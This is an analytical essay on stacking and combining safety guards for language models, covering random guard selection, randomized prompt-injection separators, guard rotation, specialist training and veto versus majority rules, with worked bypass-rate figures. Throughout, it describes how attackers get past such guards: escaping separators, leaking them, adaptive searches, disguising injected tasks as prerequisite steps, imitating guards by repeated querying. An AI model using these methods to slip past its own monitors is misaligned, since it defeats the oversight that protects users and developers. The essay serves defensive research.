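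For any given attack, random selection can't do better than running all the guards under a veto rule, where any one of them can block the prompt. It makes sense only if running them all takes too many resources, or if it stops the attacker from practising. An attacker who can practise against one fixed guard may find a prompt that is certain to work, but with random selection, a prompt is certain to work only if it gets past every guard.

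On a fixed test set, random selection also can't do better than using the better guard every time, because its bypass rate is the weighted average of the guards' miss rates. Two guards that each miss 10% of the prompts give a 10% bypass rate whether φ is 0 or 1. Any advantage has to come from the attacker's difficulty in adapting.

To see how large that advantage might be, suppose an attacker has two methods of writing prompts. Method A gets 80% of its prompts past guard 1 and 20% past guard 2, while method B gets 20% past guard 1 and 60% past guard 2. The attacker knows these rates and uses whichever method works better.

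| Defence | Method A succeeds | Method B succeeds | At least one success in five attempts with the better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard 1 only | 80% | 20% | Over 99.9% |
| Guard 2 only | 20% | 60% | 99% |
| Guard 1 for 40% of requests, guard 2 for the rest | 44% | 44% | 94% |
| Both guards, if misses are independent within each method | 16% | 12% | 58% |

The 40/60 split is best because any other split would let one of the attack methods succeed more than 44% of the time. Random selection therefore cuts the attacker's chance of success per attempt from 60% to 44%, while using only as much computation as a single guard. But most of that gain disappears after a few attempts.

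Randomizing also helps only if the attacker has to choose a method before the system picks a guard. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) points out that in network monitoring, randomizing would never beat the best fixed configuration if attackers could see each random draw before acting. In the example, an attacker who knew which guard was in use would use method A against guard 1 and method B against guard 2, and would succeed 68% of the time, more often than against guard 2 alone.

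Randomization has a good record in physical security. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026), which proposes similar methods for overseeing AI, cites Los Angeles International Airport and the US Coast Guard, which have too few patrols to cover every target and randomize their schedules. Guards for language models face a harder problem because an attacker whose prompt is blocked usually loses very little and can try again, while an intruder who runs into a patrol rarely gets another chance.

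### Random separators in an agent's prompt

The best-documented recent defence of this kind for language models randomizes part of the prompt instead of the choice of guard. It is meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. Developers often put this text between separators, such as a pair of brackets, and tell the model to ignore any instructions inside. But an attacker who knows the separator can type a closing bracket and then write instructions that appear to be outside the brackets.

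Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, proposed picking a new pair of separators at random for each request. The list of pairs can be public, since only the choice for the current request has to stay secret. If there are n pairs, an attacker who knows the list guesses correctly with probability 1/n. A wrong guess can still work, because models sometimes obey instructions inside the separators. If that happens with average probability p, then

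P(success) = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n)·p

The mixture formula applies again here, with one separator that the attacker has guessed and n − 1 that they haven't. With 100 separator pairs and p at 5%, the attack succeeds 5.95% of the time. Most of this comes from p, so even unlimited separators would only reduce it to 5%. An attacker with 20 independent attempts would then still have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

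Wang and colleagues tested the method with a list of 84 pairs against 1,200 attack prompts of 12 known types. Between 1.8% and 8.2% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

Another weakness of a fixed list is that if the model repeats a separator in its answer, the attacker can use it in later prompts and wait for it to come up again. Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, therefore generate a new pair of separators for every request from the time, a session identifier and a random number, so a leaked pair is useless for the next request. Someone who can read the system's logs might still reconstruct a pair, so they recommend adding a secret key in real deployments.

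They compared the new method with the list, mostly on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B:

| Test | Random pair from the list | New pair for each request |
|---|---|---|
| Odd spelling and urgent wording: attack succeeds | 88% | 38% |
| Same attack on DeepSeek-V4-Flash: attack succeeds | 45% | 38% |
| Instruction split into pieces: attack succeeds | 87% | 13% |
| Several methods combined: attack succeeds | 40% | 20% |
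| Fake separators in the text: real separator leaks | 47% | 0% |
| Direct request to repeat the separators: real separator leaks | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows come from 100 attempts with each method and the rest from 30. The difference on DeepSeek is small enough to be due to chance. Generating a pair takes only microseconds, and a test on 100 harmless requests found no loss of quality.

The fall from 88% to 38% probably has a cause other than unpredictability. The attack was fixed text, and no separator leaked in any of those runs, so the attacker knew nothing that a new pair could make out of date. By the formula, replacing a known list of 84 pairs with an endless supply should lower the success rate by only about one percentage point.

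The new separators may just be better ones. They are long and contain the words BEGIN and END, features that Wang and colleagues had found to work well. A single fixed separator in the same style might have worked as well against these attacks, but Dorzhiev and Liu didn't test one. The leakage results are better evidence for generating new pairs, because they concern the weakness the change was designed to remove.

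Neither study used an attacker who adapted to the defence. Such an attacker could try to raise p instead of guessing the separator. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested Spotlighting, a defence that also uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a related defence, one successful attack presented the malicious task as a step the agent had to complete before doing the user's task. An attack like this doesn't need to escape the separators, so changing them may not help much.

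### Random settings compared with fixed ones

Chen, Guo and Yan (2024) test randomness more directly in *FlexLLM*. Their defence varies the protected model's system prompt and its sampling settings, which control how often the model departs from the most likely next word. They compared a fixed setting, a setting picked at random for each request, and the full method, which makes some settings more likely than others.

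The attacks succeeded 16.0% of the time with the fixed setting, 14.9% with the random one and 4.0% with the full method, averaged over five small open models and four types of attack. Randomness alone made almost no difference. The gain came from better settings or prompts, so a developer might get most of it by finding the best combination and keeping it, though Chen and colleagues didn't test that.

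It is also unclear which settings produced the gain. The published algorithm makes a setting less likely to be chosen if it led the model to refuse jailbreaks in preliminary tests, the opposite of what a defence needs. The prompts for all four attack types came from an earlier study, so the attacker didn't adapt them to the changing settings.

### What happened with image classifiers

Image recognition researchers had this debate earlier. Attackers in that field make small changes to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it.

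Pinot and colleagues (2020) make the theoretical case for randomization in *Randomization matters*. They start with one classifier and the best attack on it, then take a second classifier that does as well as possible against that attack. They prove that a random mixture of the two beats the first classifier alone, provided that the system uses the second rarely enough. This holds even if the attacker knows the probabilities and chooses the best attack on the mixture. The theorem doesn't establish that the improvement is large, or that the mixture beats running both classifiers.

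Later experiments with randomly chosen classifiers reported large improvements for very little extra computation. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed that the standard attacks used in those experiments can seriously underestimate how vulnerable a random mixture is. They designed an attack specifically for mixtures, and against it the mixtures did worse than single classifiers trained to resist attacks. This shows that the measured gains were not real, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns a carefully chosen second classifier.

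Randomly altering the image had similar problems. According to *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021), randomized defences work against attackers with limited knowledge of the system but fail against those with full knowledge. Attackers can get around the randomness by finding a change to the image that works on average across many random draws. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Decoupled Visual Representation Masking* (2024) notes that most random defences break easily under this kind of attack, partly because they aren't random enough. Making them more random also makes it harder for the classifier to learn its task.

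In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue that designers should avoid randomness where they can if attackers may know the whole system. They found that randomness can make a defence less secure than its fixed counterpart because it helps attackers who keep trying, and that removing it makes testing easier without weakening an effective defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) is slightly more favourable, concluding that randomness rarely helps unless there is a principled reason to use it.

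The same uncertainty applies to language models. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attack by someone with full access to the system, which beat most of the fixed defences nearly every time. But when the system randomly masked or replaced parts of the text before passing it to a detector, the defence appeared to withstand more than 60% of the attacks. According to the paper, that figure shows only that this attack failed, and the true robustness is probably quite low. Alotaibi and Ahmed's perturbation layer also gives reason for caution, since it appeared to help one model but not the other.

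### Changing guards on a schedule

With rotation, an attack that gets past the current guard works every time until the guard changes. The benefit of changing guards depends on the miss correlation φ. If the old and new guards each miss 10% of attacks and φ is 0.4, about 46% of the attacks that get past the old guard will also get past the new one. A replacement that differs only slightly from the old guard will stop fewer of these attacks.

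The guards also have to change often enough. Anthropic's automated attacker needed a day or two, so if the guards changed monthly, an equally fast attacker could use its results for most of the month. Old jailbreaks would also become useful again when the developer switched back to an old guard, so an attacker facing three guards in rotation would have to beat only those three.

Rotation may be more useful against attackers who copy a guard. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025), the attacker queries a system repeatedly and uses the responses to train an imitation of its guard. The paper suggests changing the guard's policies over time so that the imitation never matches the current guard, but doesn't test this.

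Developers can also update a guard when a new attack appears rather than on a fixed schedule. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard that looks for unusual inputs and learns from them. It blocked every attack of a new type after a median of two updates, about half as many as Llama Guard needed with the same training procedure. After the updates, its F1 score on the kinds of input it was first trained on was 85%, compared with 80% for Llama Guard. However, the attacks came from ten published methods and didn't change in response to the updates.

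### Keeping a fixed configuration secret

Some defences never change but rely on a secret. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) describes one that asks a separate model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the key, an instruction in the text has probably distracted it, so the system treats the text as an attack.

Nasr and colleagues beat a trained version of this defence in every case. One of their attacks changed the model's task from judging a text's sentiment to spotting spam, but kept the same output structure. The attack's wording did not use the key.

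They also measured how much secrecy helped another defence, MELON, which runs an agent twice, the second time with a hidden dummy request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from an instruction planted in the material it read. An adaptive attack succeeded 95% of the time with full knowledge of the defence and 76% of the time with none, so secrecy made the attack somewhat harder but didn't prevent most attempts from succeeding.

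A secret is particularly hard to keep if the protected model can read it. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) ran more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations for secrets in system prompts, using an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect the secret eventually failed. Separate software that checked each answer against fixed rules before the user saw it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, and the paper promotes the company's tools. Looking for a known secret is also much easier than recognising harmful advice, so fixed rules may not work as well against jailbreaks. But the result is a good reason to keep a guard's instructions, and the probabilities for a random choice, out of the model's prompt.

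### Computation, testing and repeated attempts

None of these studies shows that choosing guards at random lowers the joint bypass rate of a language-model stack at equal computation. Chen and colleagues come closest, because picking a setting at random takes no more computation than using a fixed one, and they found almost no benefit. Dbouk and Shanbhag's results for images are worse. A useful test would compare random selection with using the better guard every time, and with running two smaller guards that together use the same computation, while the attacker adapts to each arrangement.

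Choosing guards non-randomly can also save computation. *SafeRoute* (2025) trains a small model to send difficult inputs to a large guard and the rest to a small guard. This balanced computation and accuracy better than the alternatives tested in the paper. But the choice is predictable, so an attacker could look for harmful requests that the trained model would treat as easy.

Random selection can also treat users inconsistently. A harmless question that only one of two guards would block gets an answer half the time, so one user might get help while another is refused for the same words. But its average false refusal rate is lower than a veto rule's. If two guards each block a different 1% of harmless requests, random selection refuses 1% on average and the veto rule refuses 2%.

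The system could avoid some of the inconsistency by permanently assigning each account one guard. An attack that fails once would then fail every time on that account, and an attack perfected on one account might not work on another. But the attacker would again have a fixed guard to practise against, and someone with five accounts would have the same 97% chance as someone with five attempts under random selection.

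Testing also takes more work. If the system uses a guard for 5% of requests and that guard has a serious weakness, an outside tester would need to send a prompt that exploits it 59 times to have a 95% chance of getting through. *Stochastic Security* (2020), on image classifiers, argues that a fair test has to average over enough random draws to give a stable result. The developer can avoid this repetition by running every guard separately on each test prompt, but outside testers usually can't. The developer would also have to log which guard handled each request so that mistaken refusals could be reproduced later.

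Every guard in the pool also has to be strong. Choosing with equal probability between a guard that misses 10% of attacks and one that misses 30% would give a bypass rate of 20%, compared with 10% for the better guard alone. Under a veto rule, adding the weaker guard would not raise the joint bypass rate. Maintaining several strong guards means retraining and retesting all of them, even though only one checks each request.

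Randomness works much better if attackers can't keep trying. Lakera, an AI security company, says of its own research that blocking users after four suspicious prompts greatly improved security with little effect on usability. Such a limit helps more when a single attempt is unlikely to work. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, an attacker with four attempts would succeed at least once 94% of the time. That falls to 22% if each attempt has a 5.95% chance, the figure for guessing among 100 separators. Attackers can get more attempts by opening new accounts, and a strict limit would lock out some legitimate users whose work often looks suspicious.

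## Training each layer on what the others missed

Choosing guards at random doesn't stop attacks that get past all of them. A developer who knows which attacks one guard misses can train a second guard to catch them. Littlewood and Miller showed that two versions with opposite weaknesses can fail together less often than independent ones, and this training is meant to create such weaknesses.

### A less accurate guard that makes a better partner

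Suppose guard A misses 10% of attacks, and a developer can put one of two guards behind it. The generalist also misses 10% of attacks, and it tends to miss the same ones as A. The specialist learned mostly from attacks that A missed, and it performs poorly on other attacks.

| | Generalist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Misses among all attacks | 10% | 49% |
| Misses among attacks that A misses | 60% | 40% |
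| Misses among attacks that A blocks | 4.4% | 50% |
| Attacks that get past both guards | 6% | 4% |
| Expected if misses were independent | 1% | 4.9% |
| Miss correlation φ with A | 0.56 | −0.06 |

Tested alone, the specialist lets through 49% of attacks, compared with 10% for the generalist. Behind A, the specialist lets through a third fewer attacks than the generalist, and slightly fewer than it would if its misses were independent of A's. A blocks most of the attacks that the specialist misses, so those misses do no harm while A is running. But if a software fault takes A offline, the specialist lets through nearly five times as many attacks as the generalist.

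The developer could also retrain A on the attacks it missed. If that cut A's miss rate below 4% with no extra false refusals, A alone would beat both pairs. Feng and colleagues' results give some support to this approach, since a single guard trained on all their data usually did better than six guards each trained on part of it. A specialist therefore makes most sense when the developer can't retrain A, perhaps because another company owns it, or when retraining makes A worse at catching attacks it used to block.

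### Ways to train for different weaknesses

Boosting, an old machine learning method, trains a series of classifiers on the same examples, each time increasing the weight of those the previous classifier got wrong. In the standard version, if the first classifier is wrong on 10% of examples, their weight rises ninefold relative to the rest, so they make up half the total weight for the next classifier.

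Boosting combines its classifiers by weighted vote, so later classifiers can do poorly on easy examples because the earlier ones outvote them. If any one safeguard layer can block a request, the other layers can't outvote its false alarms. A developer who copied boosting's training without its voting would therefore probably get more false refusals.

Sequential training on misses is simpler:

1. Train guard A, then attack it.
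2. Train guard B on the attacks that succeeded, along with harmless requests that A allows.
3. Attack A and B together, and train guard C on the attacks that get past both.

The attacks in the last step have to beat both guards. In the example above, A already blocks 92% of the attacks that the specialist misses, so training C on all of them would mostly teach it to catch attacks that the stack already stops.

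The agreement-penalty method trains all the guards at the same time. It minimises their errors plus a penalty for responding alike, so each guard may become less accurate in order to differ from the others.

In joint training, an attacker model learns to write prompts that a guard misses and the guard learns to catch them, repeating this for several rounds. With only one guard in the loop, this can improve that guard but doesn't train it to differ from the rest of the stack. That would require attacker prompts that also get past the other guards.

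### Image classifiers trained to differ

Researchers tried these ideas on image classifiers before language models had guards. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, trained several networks together with an agreement penalty and averaged their predictions. Their training objective was

loss = Σₖ errorₖ − α·H − β·log D

Here errorₖ is the usual error of network k, and α and β set the strength of the other two terms. D measures how differently the networks spread probability over the wrong labels. For two networks, D = 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between their lists of wrong-label probabilities. D is 0 if the two patterns match and 1 if they don't overlap, as when one network gives its leftover probability for a dog photo to "car" and "frog" and the other gives it to "plane" and "cat". The term H rewards uncertainty in the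 averaged prediction. Without it, the networks could reduce the loss by giving the wrong labels no probability, leaving no pattern for D to compare.

Pang and colleagues left the correct label out of D because making the networks disagree about it would reduce their accuracy. A guard with only two verdicts can't use the method unchanged, because excluding the correct label leaves only one wrong answer for each request, so D is always zero.

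They tested three networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker had full access to the networks and could change each pixel by up to 1% of its range. Accuracy under attack rose from 23.4% with ordinary training to 48.4% with the penalty. Like the specialist guard, the networks did worse individually but better together. On ordinary images, their average individual error rose from 8.5% to 9.5%, while the group's error fell from 6.8% to 6.6%. Training took only about 10% longer.

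The protection under attack did not last. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen published defences, including this one, and got around all of them. They were suspicious of Pang and colleagues' results partly because the original attacks had run for only ten steps. They strengthened the attack in stages:

| Attack on the released networks | Accuracy remaining |
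|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A second type of attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| The second attack repeated a few times | 0% |

Most of the apparent benefit of diversity came from the original test stopping its search too early. None of these changes exploited the agreement penalty.

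### Learning from pictures that fool the other networks

*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trains networks on each other's weaknesses more directly. The method takes two pictures, say a cat and a truck, and slightly alters the cat picture until one network processes it internally as if it were the truck, though a person still sees a cat. The other networks then train on the altered picture with the label "cat". The networks take turns supplying these pictures, so each learns to classify correctly the pictures that the others get wrong.

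DVERGE leaves each network with weaknesses but is designed to make them differ between networks. Adversarial training, the standard defence, instead trains a network on attacks against itself. The table gives the accuracy of groups of three networks when attackers could change each pixel by up to 3%. Attackers developed the "transferred" attacks on other, ordinarily trained networks.

| Training | Ordinary images | Transferred attacks | Attacks with full access |
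|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Pang and colleagues' penalty | 92.8% | 0% | 0% |
| DVERGE | 91.3% | 51.0% | 2.2% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 73.2% | 48.2% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 81.4% | 75.3% | 44.1% |

DVERGE did make the networks' weaknesses different. Only 3% to 6% of the attacks that fooled one network also fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% under Pang and colleagues' penalty. Yet an attacker with full access could still fool the group nearly every time, by aiming at all three networks together. (The group averages its members' probabilities, so an attack doesn't have to fool all of them, and these figures are not joint bypass rates.)

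Knowing the training method also helped attackers, who could train their own networks with DVERGE and practise on those. This cut the group's accuracy from 51.0% to 23.8%. Training with DVERGE took 10.5 hours, compared with one hour for ordinary training. The method also didn't always work in larger groups. In one group of five, 79% of the attacks on one network also fooled a second network.

DVERGE was not among the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, because they published before it came out. *TRS* (2021), a later method, reports better results than DVERGE against transferred attacks. Dbouk and Shanbhag then tested networks from all three methods. They confirmed that attacks rarely transferred between the networks in a group. But using a stronger attack of their own, they found that all three methods left the system vulnerable when it picked one network at random for each image.

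The protection therefore held up only against attackers who can't practise on the system itself. Adding DVERGE to adversarial training also improved accuracy on ordinary images by about four percentage points, but reduced accuracy against attackers with full access by a similar amount. Someone attacking a commercial chatbot is between the two kinds of attacker in the table. They can't see inside the guards, but unlike the attackers who relied on transfer, they can try prompts on the real stack and see the results.

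### Language-model guards that learn from attacks

Most recent work on language-model guards trains one guard on its own mistakes. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, built a guard called DuoGuard by training it against a model that generates difficult examples. The process has four steps:

1. Start with about two million texts labelled safe or unsafe.
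2. Have the generator write eight variants of each text that keep its label, in English, French, German or Spanish.
3. Add the variants that the guard misclassifies to the training data.
4. Retrain the guard from scratch on the larger collection, train the generator to write more variants like the ones that fooled the guard, and repeat.

The added examples include harmless texts that the guard flagged, so the process also targets false refusals. Deng and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this contest converges to an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. But a guard at equilibrium may still miss many attacks.

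DuoGuard has only half a billion parameters, but its F1 score averaged 74.9 out of 100 on six English benchmarks, compared with 63.4 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that look harmful, DuoGuard scored 82.3 and Llama Guard 3 scored 88.4. Each score is for a guard working alone, and Deng and colleagues did not measure a joint bypass rate. A small change to the third step, keeping a harmful variant only if it also gets past the guard's intended partner, would turn the process into training for a specialist.

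Two other systems work in a similar way. In *DARWIN* (2026), an attacker keeps a growing collection of jailbreak strategies and learns which one to try after another fails, and the guard trains on the resulting prompts. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard in use at Sangfor Technologies, a security company. When faced with an unfamiliar threat, this guard tends either to block too much or to detect too little, and the system rebalances the training data to correct this. Both designs aim to correct one guard's errors rather than to cover what another guard misses.

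*CorrectGuard* (2026) is closer to the specialist in the example. It trains a separate model for each of three existing guards to predict when that guard's verdict is wrong. Each guard needs its own predictor because the three make different mistakes on the same inputs. A developer could use such a predictor as a second layer that blocks a request when the first guard's "safe" verdict looks unreliable. But accurate error prediction doesn't prove that this would lower the joint bypass rate, because many of the errors it finds could be false refusals.

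### When one guard learns from another's catches

In *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), an input guard learns from an output guard. The input guard compares each prompt with a library of known jailbreaks, then with summaries of published attack methods. The output guard compares the model's answer with answers that earlier jailbreaks produced. When the output guard catches an attack that the input guard missed, the system saves the prompt as a candidate for the library.

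In one test, the input guard caught 3.3% of attacks when its library was empty and 80.0% after the system had processed about 90 attack prompts. These figures cover only the input guard. The output guard had to catch an attack before the input guard could learn from it, so part of the improvement may come from catching the same attacks earlier, which saves computation but doesn't stop more attacks.

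Chang and colleagues measured both guards together, but not before and after this feedback. They used prompts that had drawn harmful answers from ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model. Of every thousand prompts, about 137 got past the input guard. The output guard caught 22 of these, and 115 got past both. The system can learn from the 22, but neither guard flags the 115, which matter most for the joint bypass rate.

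Two guards trained on each other this way could each look much better without adding protection. Suppose each misses 10% of attacks and 4% get past both, so φ is 0.33. If each guard learns to catch everything the other catches, but nothing else, each one's miss rate falls to 4%. However, 4% of attacks still get past both, and φ rises to 1. Yang's extra rules for cloud systems had a similar result, because every judge already caught the additional actions that the rules caught.

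A guard trained on attacks that another layer missed may also learn to recognise similar attacks that used to get past both layers. To find the attacks that still get past both, developers need a source outside the stack, such as paid attackers, user reports or a slower review of past conversations.

### Too few misses, and attackers who move on

The better a stack is, the fewer misses there are to train on. If guard A misses 1% of attacks, 10,000 test attacks yield about 100 misses, and the developer must keep some for testing. Even if all 100 went to testing and the specialist missed 40, its true miss rate on such attacks could plausibly be from 30% to 50%. Anthropic's bounty hunters found one high-risk vulnerability in the system with the probe, which is far too little to train a guard on. Automated attackers can supply more examples, and a generator like DuoGuard's can write variants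 of each one, but training on many variants of one attack may do little to help a guard catch a different kind.

Attackers can also change their methods once a guard has learned the old ones. Chang and colleagues' feedback worked almost perfectly on attacks that reuse a template, but much less well on two automated methods that keep rewriting the prompt, because the new prompts had less in common with those in the library. When Man and colleagues trained their FORK guard against an attacker, the first two guard updates cut the average attack success rate on the training cases from 51.0% to 32.7%, but the attacker kept improving against the current guard.

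A specialist is particularly exposed to such changes because it was trained on the attacks A used to miss. If attackers find a new way past A, the specialist may do no better than it does on attacks in general, where it misses about half.

Guards trained on the same pool of successful attacks will probably share more of their remaining misses, as Feng and colleagues' five guards did. A shared pool can still help a developer who wants one good guard. Deng and colleagues found that examples chosen because they fooled one small guard also helped to train two others, including one from a different model family, which reached similar average scores.

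Withholding some attacks from each layer's training might preserve the differences between layers, but results on images suggest that the lost robustness could outweigh the benefit. Attackers with full access to the networks cut the accuracy of DVERGE's networks to 2.2%, compared with 48.2% for networks trained on attacks against themselves. A layer deliberately left weak against some attacks relies on the other layers to stop them, and an attacker may find a way past those layers too.

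### False refusals from a specialist

The attacks that A misses are often the ones that look most like ordinary requests. A specialist trained to catch them has to distinguish them from very similar harmless requests, so it is likely to add false refusals.

Suppose 100 of every million requests are attacks, and layer A misses 10 of them. The generalist catches 4 of those 10 and the specialist catches 6. If the specialist also wrongly blocks 0.1 percentage points more of the harmless requests, it catches two more attacks than the generalist but refuses about 1,000 more harmless requests. That may be worth it for requests about nerve agents, but probably not for mild insults.

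Adding more specialists can raise false alarms while catching few or no extra attacks. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) gives an example from a related task, detecting when the traffic that a safety classifier receives has changed. The best single detector caught 46 of 49 changes and the best pair caught 48. A third detector caught nothing more but could still add false alarms. Part of the pair's advantage could also come from a higher false alarm rate, because the detectors' thresholds were not tightened to compensate. A developer adding a specialist guard should set its threshold so that the whole stack refuses no more harmless requests than before, then check whether the stack still lets fewer attacks through.

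## Combining several guards' verdicts

A specialist guard's false alarms matter so much because, under a veto rule, a single alarm blocks the request. If the system refused only when at least two guards flagged a request, many of those false alarms would not cause refusals, but some attacks that only the specialist detected would get through. How much a developer gains from guards that behave differently therefore depends on the rule for combining their verdicts.

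The choice of rule applies only to guards. A refusal by the protected model always acts as a veto, because it leaves no harmful answer to release. Under any rule except the veto, an attack can succeed without getting past every guard, so the figures below count attacks that get past the combination.

### Three guards under different rules

Suppose three guards each miss 10% of attacks and flag 1% of harmless requests, and their errors are independent. Under a veto rule, where any one guard can block a request, an attack gets through only if all three miss it, which happens 0.1% of the time (0.1³). The system refuses a harmless request if at least one guard flags it, which happens 2.97% of the time (1 − 0.99³).

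Under a majority rule, the system refuses a request if at least two of the three guards flag it. An attack gets through if at least two miss it:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

The same calculation for harmless requests gives 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or 0.03%. The majority rule lets through 28 times as many attacks as the veto but refuses only about a hundredth as many harmless requests.

If 100 of every million requests are attacks, the veto stops about three more attacks than the majority rule but refuses about 29,400 more harmless requests.

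False refusals under a veto also add up as a developer adds guards or checks. Ten guards like these would refuse 9.6% of harmless requests. A guard that wrongly fires on only 0.1% of an agent's steps would interrupt 18% of harmless tasks that take 200 steps. (The seven layers around Vicuna reached a false refusal rate of 83%, though partly because some of them changed how the model behaved.)

A system can also vary its response with the number of guards that flag a request. It might refuse the request if two guards flag it, and run a slower check or refer it to a human if only one does.

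### What overlap does under each rule

Real guards tend to make the same errors. Suppose that 10% of attacks are hard, and that each guard misses 64% of the hard ones and 4% of the rest. Each still misses 10% overall, but the miss correlation φ is now 0.36. Suppose also that 1% of harmless requests look suspicious, and that each guard flags about 60% of those and 0.4% of the rest. Each guard still flags 1% overall, and the correlation between their false alarms is also 0.36.

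| Rule | Attacks that pass, independent errors | Attacks that pass, overlapping errors | Harmless requests refused, independent errors | Harmless requests refused, overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if any guard flags (veto) | 0.1% | 2.6% | 2.97% | 2.1% |
| Refuse if two of three flag | 2.8% | 7.5% | 0.03% | 0.66% |
| Refuse only if all three flag | 27.1% | 19.9% | 0.0001% | 0.22% |

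Under the veto, overlapping misses let through 26 times as many attacks, but overlapping false alarms reduce refusals by nearly a third. The best guards to combine this way therefore miss different attacks but raise false alarms on the same harmless requests.

Under the majority rule, overlapping errors increase both missed attacks and false refusals. False refusals rise about 22-fold because two guards often raise the same false alarm. If all three guards must flag a request to block it, overlapping misses help, because a single guard's miss is enough to let an attack through.

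### Comparing rules at the same false refusal rate

In this example, the veto stops more attacks partly because it refuses more requests of all kinds. A fairer comparison sets a limit on the share of harmless requests the whole system may refuse, then adjusts each guard's threshold to meet that limit.

This requires an assumption about the guards' scores. Suppose that each guard's scores for harmless requests follow a bell curve, and its scores for attacks follow another of the same width, centred 3.61 standard deviations higher. At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless requests, such a guard misses 10% of attacks, as before. If errors are independent and the whole system may refuse 1% of harmless requests, the results are:

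| Rule | Harmless requests each guard may flag | Attacks each guard misses | Attacks that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guard | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Refuse if any of three flags (veto) | 0.33% | 18.5% | 0.63% |
| Refuse if two of three flag | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.12% |
| Refuse only if all three flag | 21.5% | 0.24% | 0.72% |

The majority rule now lets through about a fifth as many attacks as the veto, because its guards can be much more sensitive. This ranking depends on the guards' scores following bell curves. If guards either detect an attack clearly or miss it completely, as fixed patterns do, more sensitive thresholds catch hardly anything extra and the veto does better.

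The ranking also assumes that attackers don't adapt. An attacker who finds a reliable way past two of the three guards can beat a majority rule, however good the third guard is, whereas a veto requires them to get the same prompt past all three.

Holding the false refusal rate fixed also means that adding a guard can let more attacks through. An extra guard with a veto can only block more attacks if the thresholds stay the same. Suppose instead that a developer divides the permitted 1% of false refusals equally between the original guard and a new one. The original guard then has to raise fewer alarms, and its miss rate rises from 10% to 15.1%. If the new guard catches only a fifth of those misses, 12.1% of attacks get through, compared with 10% before. The new guard has to catch about a third of them to break even.

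The developer could avoid the loss by giving the new guard a smaller share of the false refusals, or by leaving it out. Real guards can have this problem too. At a combined false alarm rate of 1%, none of Karne's pairs did better under a veto than the best single guard, and Feng and colleagues' five similar guards did slightly worse together than one alone.

Published results often leave out this adjustment. OpenAI says the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and that they can inconvenience harmless users. Without a false refusal rate, the tenfold increase doesn't show how much better the safeguards are at telling harmful from harmless activity.

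OpenAI reports both rates for GPT-6 Astra's biology safeguards. It says the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. If every refusal depended on a single score with the bell curves described above, making Sol strict enough to refuse 4.7% of harmless requests would have raised its catch rate to about 86%.

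Greater strictness could therefore explain the whole improvement. The calculation is crude because several layers produce the refusals and the test also counts evasive answers. Some of the extra caution came from the model itself. In OpenAI's own biology tests, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.1% for Sol to 2.2% for Astra, while unsafe responses to the most severe prompts fell from 5.7% to 0.2%.

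The adjustment can also change which version of a guard looks better. Wang and colleagues tested WildGuard in two setups with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When WildGuard read only the prompt, attacks succeeded 14.3% of the time on average, and it flagged more than 10% of the harmless requests from OR-Bench. When it also read the model's answer, attacks succeeded 15.8% of the time, but it flagged fewer than 5% of those requests. The prompt-only version looks better if attack success is the only measure.

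### Weighing verdicts and scores

Counting flags treats every guard's verdict as equally informative. A more general method asks how much more often a guard gives a particular verdict to attacks than to harmless requests. This is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(verdict | attack) / P(verdict | harmless request)

For each of the three guards in the example, a flag has a ratio of 0.9/0.01, or 90, and a pass has a ratio of 0.1/0.99, or about 0.1. If the guards' errors are independent, the ratios multiply. The last two columns show the chance that a request is an attack, each assuming a different share of attacks among all requests.

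| Guards that flag the request | Combined ratio | If 1 in 10,000 requests is an attack | If 1 in 100 is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.92 | 0.009% | 0.9% |
| Two | 818 | 7.6% | 89% |
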